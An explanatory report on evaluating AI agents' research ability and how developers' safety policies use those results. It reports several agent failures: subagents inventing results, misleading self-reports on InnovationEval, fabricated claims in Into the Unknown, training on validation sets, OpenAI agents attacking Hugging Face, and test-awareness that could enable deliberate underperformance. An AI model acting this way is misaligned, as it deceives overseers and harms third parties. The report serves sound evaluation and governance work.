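Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, recruited many more people. They studied ten faults in AI models, such as deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and giving in to hostile prompts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for a small open model and had each method scored on several benchmarks. A method scored zero if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

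For the human baseline, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way they scored the agents' methods.

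The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and their search passed it after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each would cost about $130 in model fees, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. These figures don't establish that the agents were more efficient, because the researchers submitted one idea without seeing any results, while the agents saw each method's score and tried again. Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine.

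The number of attempts also favours the agents. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, while there were only about four human ideas per fault. If the agents' and humans' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would still be about 1.6 standard deviations ahead of the best of four. Some of that gap would come from luck in scoring.

Luck can't fully explain the agents' results, because their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those tests compared the methods with an untrained model, not with the human ideas.

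Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that started without one, and the two groups did about equally well. So on problems like these, an expert's opening suggestion adds little once the agents have read the literature. This is surprising because human directions helped in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Chen's agents ran on a newer model and began by surveying earlier work, either of which might have made human directions unnecessary.

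One part of the paper compares an agent with an expert team working at something like full strength. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, which is impressively few, it raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. The agent didn't beat the team's result, even though it was optimising for the audit directly and the team had many other goals.

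### Few tasks, quick feedback and small baselines

Eight tasks is a small sample, and Opus 5.5's multiplier on individual tasks may be far above or below 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn found that multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, which is why the interval is so wide. They argue that the trend is more reliable than any single figure, because a task that gives one model an unusually high multiplier tends to do the same for the others. They refitted the trend in many ways, and the typical doubling time was always between 2.5 and 3.0 months. But the refits use the same eight tasks, and other tasks might give a different trend.

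Halving the width of the interval (on a logarithmic scale) would take roughly four times as many tasks. At three experts per task and $9,123 per attempt, human baselines for the 24 additional tasks would cost about $660,000.

The objection about feedback is more serious. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes under ten minutes, but many questions in AI research take weeks and a lot of computing to settle. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, and do significantly worse when the work needs strategic judgement.

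Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection on four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the validation set. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models coped partly by building their own tests, and Opus 5 did this better. With only four tasks, the drops aren't statistically significant. The experts didn't try these versions and would presumably have done worse on them too, so 0.54 doesn't mean Opus 5 is half as good as an expert under these conditions.

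Models look less capable on InnovationEval, and Owen and Bye concluded from it that AI can't yet automate AI R&D. This conflicts with TasteVal less than it seems to. GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell well short of the published method on InnovationEval, has a multiplier of only 0.59 on TasteVal. A published method is also harder to match than the best of three people working for 40 GPU-hours, because it is one of a whole field's successes.

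TasteVal's human baseline is good for its size, but a larger group's best attempt would probably have been better. The experts also worked without AI assistance, which few would do in their own jobs. Jaffe and Sherburn reply that the comparison is also unfair to models, since an agent with $9,000 to spend could do much better than one that spends $282. They found some evidence for this when they made Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% at 53% higher cost, though the interval for that gain includes zero. They also found no clear signs that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU-hours.

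None of these experiments tests whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and the evidence suggests that models are weak at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with what research communities went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

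The gap matters because people use TasteVal's growth rate in forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research might speed itself up. This raised the model's probability that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes, among other things, that models are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments.

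### Leaving room above the experts

A task can show better-than-expert ability only if a better result than the experts' is possible and the score reflects it. A replication benchmark's rubric gives no credit for improving on the paper's own result. The PGR has a similar problem, since 1 means matching a student trained on correct labels and the agents have already reached 0.97. TasteVal's tasks have a limit far beyond the experts' results, usually a theoretical one such as the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. If a weak solution has a loss of 6, the best expert 5 and a perfect predictor 3, the scale runs from 6 down to 3 and the expert is a third of the way along it.

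The score also has to be continuous, and evaluators need a way to extend the scale as models improve. Jaffe and Sherburn can add a new reference model whenever the old one falls too far behind, without changing any earlier score.

A score above the expert baseline shows little about an agent's ability unless experts can do well on the task within the budget. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, on three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general ability scored above zero. An agent needed only a small improvement to win on those faults, so its wins there are weak evidence of ability. Jaffe and Sherburn require that an expert can far exceed a weak solution within 40 GPU-hours, and a person attempts every task before it enters the benchmark.

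Researchers take steps to make sure that a high score is real. A hidden test set limits what an agent can gain from repeated submissions, and agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment exploited the lack of a hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn also had people and agents try to break each task in advance, and an auditor later checked every submission for cheating. It flagged none of the official submissions from the newest models, although weaker models sometimes trained on the validation set.

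The hardest choice is between private and public tasks. A private task keeps solutions out of training data, but it has no history of human effort, so it can show a lead in efficiency or quality but never a convincing record. A public problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun has a history of human effort, but models may have seen the solutions. Unsolved problems in mathematics partly avoid this difficulty, because experts have tried and failed to solve them and there is no solution to memorise. Hall and Myers remark on how quickly AI is now solving them.

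Few problems in AI R&D are like that. Above all, METR wants test problems to resemble the work of leading laboratories. But it acknowledges that its other conditions limit it to simpler problems, which could make agents look more useful than they are.

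## Research questions with no fixed metric

The tasks on which agents outdid experts all came with a number to improve, but many research questions have none. To find out whether a chatbot's personality has separate parts, for example, a scientist or an agent must first decide what counts as a part, how to measure one, and what evidence would convince a sceptical colleague. No program can score the result, so someone who knows the subject has to read it.

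### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kapoor's group built its two projects around questions of this kind and published the results in August 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls the group's method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, without seeing the paper, and then writes its own. The original authors review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the answer or find it online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

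Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included people at AISI, concerns personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that a language model shows across conversations. The agent had to find out whether a persona consists of separate traits that people can control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other paper concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about rows of a table after reading some labelled examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN's accuracy drops on new data. The alarm has to work without the correct answers, which nobody has yet, and stay silent when the data change in ways that don't lower accuracy.

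Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question it had $3,000 of model credits, a separate GPU budget, its own computer and open web access. It could start subagents and check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could also have drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents originally had five days. At the deadline, they submitted drafts that their own reviewing subagent rated a weak reject, along with a list of experiments they would run with more time. The group gave them a sixth day. Otherwise, people intervened mainly to fix a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

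### Good engineering, rejected papers

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, and neither reviewer had much doubt about it.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa of AISI, who reviewed the persona paper, thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand and measured them badly. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, such as formal writing, and counted words typical of that trait in the model's output. A higher count might show only that the model had picked up vocabulary.

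The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed that paper, knew from experience that those signals don't work, so the agent's experimental results were correct, but they can't rule out every other signal. The agent's substitute alarm didn't use the model's internals and closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones.

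Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by how smoothly the agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Kapoor's group had asked twelve of its collaborators for predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who answered a question about failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every error except the fault in the scaffold.

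The persona agent also produced a result that interested its reviewer. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent trained models only on the style of such answers, and they did not develop the general bad behaviour. Africa suspected that this was largely because the training set was small, which would make the finding less interesting than it looks.

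### Where the projects went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports five recurring failures, which the team found by spending over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires, responded unimaginatively to criticism, were reluctant to abandon a failing approach, used time and money poorly, and drifted from their instructions.

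The agents showed poor judgement early, when they dropped promising ideas on weak evidence. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small handwritten or artificially generated dataset, and moved to something safer when the test failed. But small tests often miss real effects. If six ideas were all sound and each test had a 30% chance of showing it, an agent that dropped every idea after one failed test would discard about four. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods and ended it after five hours.

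AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and Africa noticed that the hypotheses became less interesting each time. One problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. The agents also put too much weight on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, which recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which describes a separate test of research agents, also warns against relying on that tool alone.

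The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction after that, with more than a hundred hours left. It could have come close to starting over by launching a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents that way. The assignment may have contributed, because it required the agent to hand in a paper and gave it no option to report that it was stuck.

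The agents used their budgets poorly, perhaps because they misjudged their own speed. They learned from text written by people, for whom six days is a short time to write a paper, but an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. They also broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews, and how long the paper could be. They had acknowledged these rules at the start, and Kapoor's group thinks the agents lost track of them as the scaffold compressed the history of the run. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

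The two agents' failures did not include dishonesty. Both dropped their initial claims, which would have been easier to publish, when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

### The repeat, and the limits of two papers

Kapoor's group repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had held Opus 4.8 back. Like Opus 4.8, the new agent ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and left figures badly formatted. It managed its budget differently from Opus 4.8, but no better. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Its one improvement was finding and using a dataset that had changed in the real world.

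This makes the scaffold a less likely explanation, though it covers only one of the two questions. According to Huxiu, some outside experts still think tighter controls in the scaffold would have prevented some of the failures. A small trial supports the doubters. When the group asked Claude Fable 5 to rewrite the scaffold after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, the same mistake the research agents made.

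Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They were also co-authors of the evaluation and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote, in a comment he left out of the formal review, that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. Kapoor and several colleagues are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. It is reassuring that the agents' own reviewing subagent also rejected the papers, for many of the same reasons, and that the group published the human reviews. The group also released the agent's paper and detailed logs for the persona project, but not for the TabPFN project, because the original TabPFN paper is not yet public.

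The models are now a bigger limitation. Kapoor's group plans follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have successors. The group wanted to test Fable 5 in the summer but couldn't, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities on frontier AI R&D.

Tests of other open-ended work suggest that newer models still fall short. In October 2026, scientists at US national laboratories gave nine agents unpublished research directions in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. *Into the Unknown* reports that none of the 135 papers the agents produced met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 of them failed an integrity check, usually because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. The agents in the shadow evaluations were far more honest, perhaps because they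 had been told to double-check.

In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) described 25 machine-learning problems on which agents get 12 hours and design their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell below the target. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

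### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval lies between the speedrun and a shadow evaluation because the agent has a score to raise but must come up with the method itself. It has to match SDPO, a technique that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the first two agents, got only 15% of SDPO's gain at equal running time, and Owen and Bye think that even this came from copying methods it already had access to.

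The agents' reports on their own work were misleading. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated training runs only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Each agent also described its new mechanism in detail, though the mechanism did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind it. Most of the statements were true, but a reader would have concluded that the method was new and useful. A laboratory that used such an agent would have to check all of its results by hand, which would cancel much of the benefit.

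The agents had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as having them. Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but its results were still worse than the paper's.

The test has so far used only one technique, which was successful. Most ideas that researchers try never become papers, so an agent that matched SDPO would have done better than most human projects. If Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 also applied in these runs, the model may be capable of a better result. Owen and Bye also point out that models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

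### AI-written papers under peer review

Some developers have submitted their systems' papers to conferences instead of using purpose-built tests. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 in a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers an AI had written. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. Intology went further, getting a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The paper presents an automatic method for getting language models to break their rules over a long conversation, so the method's success was fairly easy to measure.

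Blind review has an advantage over shadow evaluation because reviewers can't mark a paper down for being AI-written if they don't know that it is. But acceptance depends a good deal on luck. NeurIPS tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

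Luck matters more when a developer can easily produce many papers. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success, and need not mention the rejections. Reviewers have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every line. They can tell whether a paper reads like good research, but they are much less likely to notice that an experiment never took place or that the numbers don't match the agent's records. Those were the usual reasons for failing the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*.

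One accepted paper shows that a system can sometimes produce work that passes for a conference paper. To learn how often it does, evaluators would need a list of every submission in advance and an account of how much people helped with each one.

### Can models tell good research from bad?

If a model could reliably recognise good research, an agent could generate many ideas and keep the best. TASTE is the most direct test of this skill. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, starting from the questions underlying human researchers' proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

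The researchers themselves often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences matched 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that the researcher was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a difference of at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. That estimate is probably a little low because it compares scores that different people gave to the two proposals. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

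TASTE therefore covers only clear cases, and models still did badly on them, scoring from about 41% to 60%. Only Fable 5's 60% was too high to be explained by guessing. It reached that score only at maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort. Models' choices also shifted by up to 25 percentage points depending on which proposal came first.

Some of Fable 5's trouble looks fixable. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, where guessing would get about nine. The models seem to have favored the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those pairs.

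A reader commenting on the forum version by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might change both scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

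Other measures of research judgement give mixed results. *TastyBench* found that models are poor at predicting which papers will gain citations fastest, though its creators doubt that citations are a good measure of quality. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a more favourable finding from Anthropic, which compared models' suggestions with researchers' decisions in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step won 50% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos's won 60%. These results are compatible, because choosing the next experiment is easier when a person has already picked the project and the earlier results are available.

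Agents also check work better when they can run it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents share a preprint server and review each other's studies for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents corrected their own claims in public before publishing. But they had few new ideas, even though the organisers had limited most of the work to small models to make everything easy to test.

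### Why proofs of famous problems came first

Over the same months, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and in November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Riemann proof as made with Claude in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, but does not yet assess it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

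Differences between model generations can't account for the contrast, because the same model, GPT-6 Astra, had a near-perfect mathematics score and fell short of SDPO on InnovationEval, despite having probably seen the paper. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz similarly complains that Astra's successor can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants.

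Much of the difference comes from having a reliable check. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of having found one, and the checker will pick it out. Suppose instead that an agent has 16 research ideas, one of them good, and chooses by comparing them in pairs until one is left. A judge that is right 60% of the time in each of the four rounds would end up with the good idea 13% of the time (0.6⁴), compared with 6% for picking at random. At 77% accuracy, the figure for people on TASTE, it would be 35%. An agent without a checker therefore gains much less from trying many times.

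A check also helps in training, because developers can automatically reward a model for every correct answer. Kapoor's group suggests that a model that could reliably judge research might drive quick progress in the same way. The reviewing subagent in the group's experiments never recommended accepting a poor draft, which is encouraging, but it never saw a good one, so it may reject everything. The TASTE results cast doubt on whether today's models can judge research reliably enough.

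Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and agreed that it was worth proving. The persona agent had to choose what to prove, and its reviewer's main complaint was that the result had no clear use.

A score alone doesn't help an agent as much as a proof checker does. Each attempt at InnovationEval takes many GPU-hours and its score varies by chance, so an agent can make only a few attempts and can mistake luck for progress. Agents do better on the NanoGPT speedrun, where a run takes minutes and evaluators can repeat it dozens of times, so the feedback is closer to that in mathematics.

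Checkability explains less about originality. Models can produce new ideas, since their proofs of problems that generations of mathematicians could not solve must contain some. The agents in the shadow evaluations also began with ideas that their reviewers respected. They failed later, when the ideas ran into problems and the agents had no checker to help them decide whether to persist or start again. Kapoor's co-authors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

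How much this matters for AI R&D depends on how much of the work has a quick check. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on goals such as making models run faster, and slower progress elsewhere. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s and leave the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents made half of the work a hundred times faster, the overall pace would only double. If they did the same for 90% of the work, the work overall would go about nine times as fast. Nobody yet knows which share is closer to the real one at a leading AI laboratory.

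## How developers use project tasks in safety decisions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a written safety policy that calls for extra precautions once AI does the company's own research or greatly speeds it up. Each company has to estimate for itself how close its models are to that point, and project tasks supply part of the evidence. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on policies like these, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance.

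### The thresholds in three policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI R&D, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one, which a model can reach in either of two ways. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one for faster research and one for full automation.

| Threshold | Definition | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls |
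| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | A strong argument that the risk is low, and outside review |
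| Google, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 and a safety case |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any team improving Google's AI, at similar cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |

These definitions describe what happens inside a company and don't mention benchmark scores, so a test can't directly show that a model has met one, though it can more easily show that a model hasn't. An agent that can't speed up a small training script in a week can't replace the research staff, provided the evaluators tried hard to get a good result from it. An agent that succeeds may still be unable to replace them, because the staff do many things that the task leaves out.

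Anthropic explains what it means by doubled progress with an example in which computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth. AI would therefore have to make algorithmic research three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, agents ten times as fast as people would have to take over about three quarters of the work to do that.

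OpenAI's Critical threshold asks for a fivefold speedup, so a company could cross Anthropic's line well before OpenAI's. Google gives no number for "substantially".

### What crossing a threshold requires

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach High that OpenAI released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach High.

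The new rating changed little in the formal requirements. The framework already requires High-standard security for models rated High in hacking or in biology and chemistry, and the GPT-5.6 models had both ratings. OpenAI added monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2, though Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

A Critical rating doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for never defining "adequate safeguards". The wording may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI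 was revising the framework in August.

Restrictions can still slow work on a particular model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during the summer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July and stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models for two weeks. It added further limits on 7 August because of early evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking. Over the next week, computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while use by other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

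Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of that computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers had moved to models that the limits didn't cover. Researchers would probably do the same under future thresholds, which would then do little to slow AI research as a whole unless the restriction covered every model.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include complete logs of the company's AI development, ambitious security projects and published risk reports. Under the recommendations, which go further, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive couldn't get around its rules on using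 the models, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals.

Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. But it promises to delay development if it has crossed the threshold, can't show that the risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That evidence would be hard to get in late 2026, because several companies are releasing models of similar ability.

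Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has passed either threshold or uses it internally for high-risk purposes. It doesn't require one for further development. For full automation, it recommends security level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but says the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

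### Pass marks in hours of human work

To decide whether a model is near a threshold, developers have often compared it with people working for a set time. Anthropic's early policy referred to tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). METR says the system card for Claude Opus 5 lists AI R&D tasks, each with the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. An agent passes if it beats that score.

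Suppose an expert makes a program 30% faster after 8 hours and 45% faster after 40. An agent that makes it 38% faster passes the 8-hour mark but not the 40-hour one, so its work on this task matches between 8 and 40 hours of expert work. If the evaluators had recorded the expert's progress throughout, they could look up when the expert reached 38% and report, say, 20 hours. That method keeps more of the information from each run, but it requires many more measurements of people. A single mark also makes sense for work that is useful only when finished.

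A pass mark based on human performance fixes how long the person worked, but evaluators set the agent's budget separately. The mark is also uncertain because experts' times vary widely. A score that one person reached in 8 hours might take a typical expert 3 hours or 24.

When developers use a test to make a safety decision, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look further from the threshold than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

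Models might now cause the same error themselves. According to Mowshowitz's review of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could hold back, though it won't necessarily do so. In its framework, OpenAI tells evaluators either to find a way around deliberate underperformance or to assume the highest score the model might be capable of.

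### What replaced the saturated tests

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and has promised one for every clearly more capable model.

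Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer contained the entry-level threshold. The policy has a separate category for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, which partly overlaps with the old threshold. But the lowest remaining threshold for automated research requires AI to replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress, and project tasks provide much less evidence about either. Anthropic suggests that it might be worth adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

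The policy defines its threshold partly by the pace of progress, so Anthropic has begun to measure that pace. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimates how much recent progress came from AI's contribution to research, which requires separating that contribution from the effects of human research and more computing power. Even a good estimate comes late, because the acceleration shows up only after the improved model exists, as METR points out.

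In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. That makes staff surveys less useful. An engineer can report writing code twice as fast, but if computing power still limits the experiments, the next model may not arrive any sooner.

METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, mostly because of AI, is almost exactly at the policy's threshold, but its range (1.3 to 3 times) extends well above and below it. METR's baseline runs up to October 2025, whereas the policy's is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The policy's test also includes whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. So the company could defend saying either that it had met the threshold or that it hadn't, and the answer might depend on the choice of baseline.

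OpenAI still uses tests to rate its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that decide whether a model is High for self-improvement from those included for information. The card also has evaluations for the Critical level in biology and hacking, but none in its self-improvement section. One reason may be that there is no agreed definition of a superhuman research scientist. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts on TasteVal, which makes it superhuman in a narrow sense. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, the framework doesn't explain how a superhuman scientist would differ from a model that is superhuman in this sense.

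### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, before June, agents across its research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

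The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, which is only loosely related to how much they achieve. Agents often work several times faster than people, so an agent-workday might contain a week of human work. It might also contain a failed experiment, or a task that nobody would have given to a person. Use also varied widely among researchers, with the median using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices and the top tenth using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

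Agents' success at the tasks researchers give them is closer to what a benchmark measures. A model sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

This means that agents finished fewer than half of those tasks alone, even if every attempt succeeded in the end. If 80% succeeded, for instance, fewer than 40% succeeded without help. On METR's definition of a time horizon, which counts only unaided work, the agents' 50% horizon on these tasks was therefore below four to eight hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, in the same period, was almost 12 hours. (The comparison is rough, because researchers sometimes step in when an agent would have managed alone, and OpenAI's figures include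 weaker models from early in the year.)

OpenAI's success rates may still overstate how well agents do, because they leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain, and agents do best on work with a clear outcome. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods are preliminary.

Researchers have also changed what they use agents for. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the categories of Epoch AI's O*NET for AI R&D. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents produced much more in every category, with marked growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share. This fits the evidence that agents are weak at choosing problems, though researchers might also prefer to do the planning themselves.

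The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI warns that agents are not the only cause, because its computing power has also grown since 2025. It also expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures, since the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

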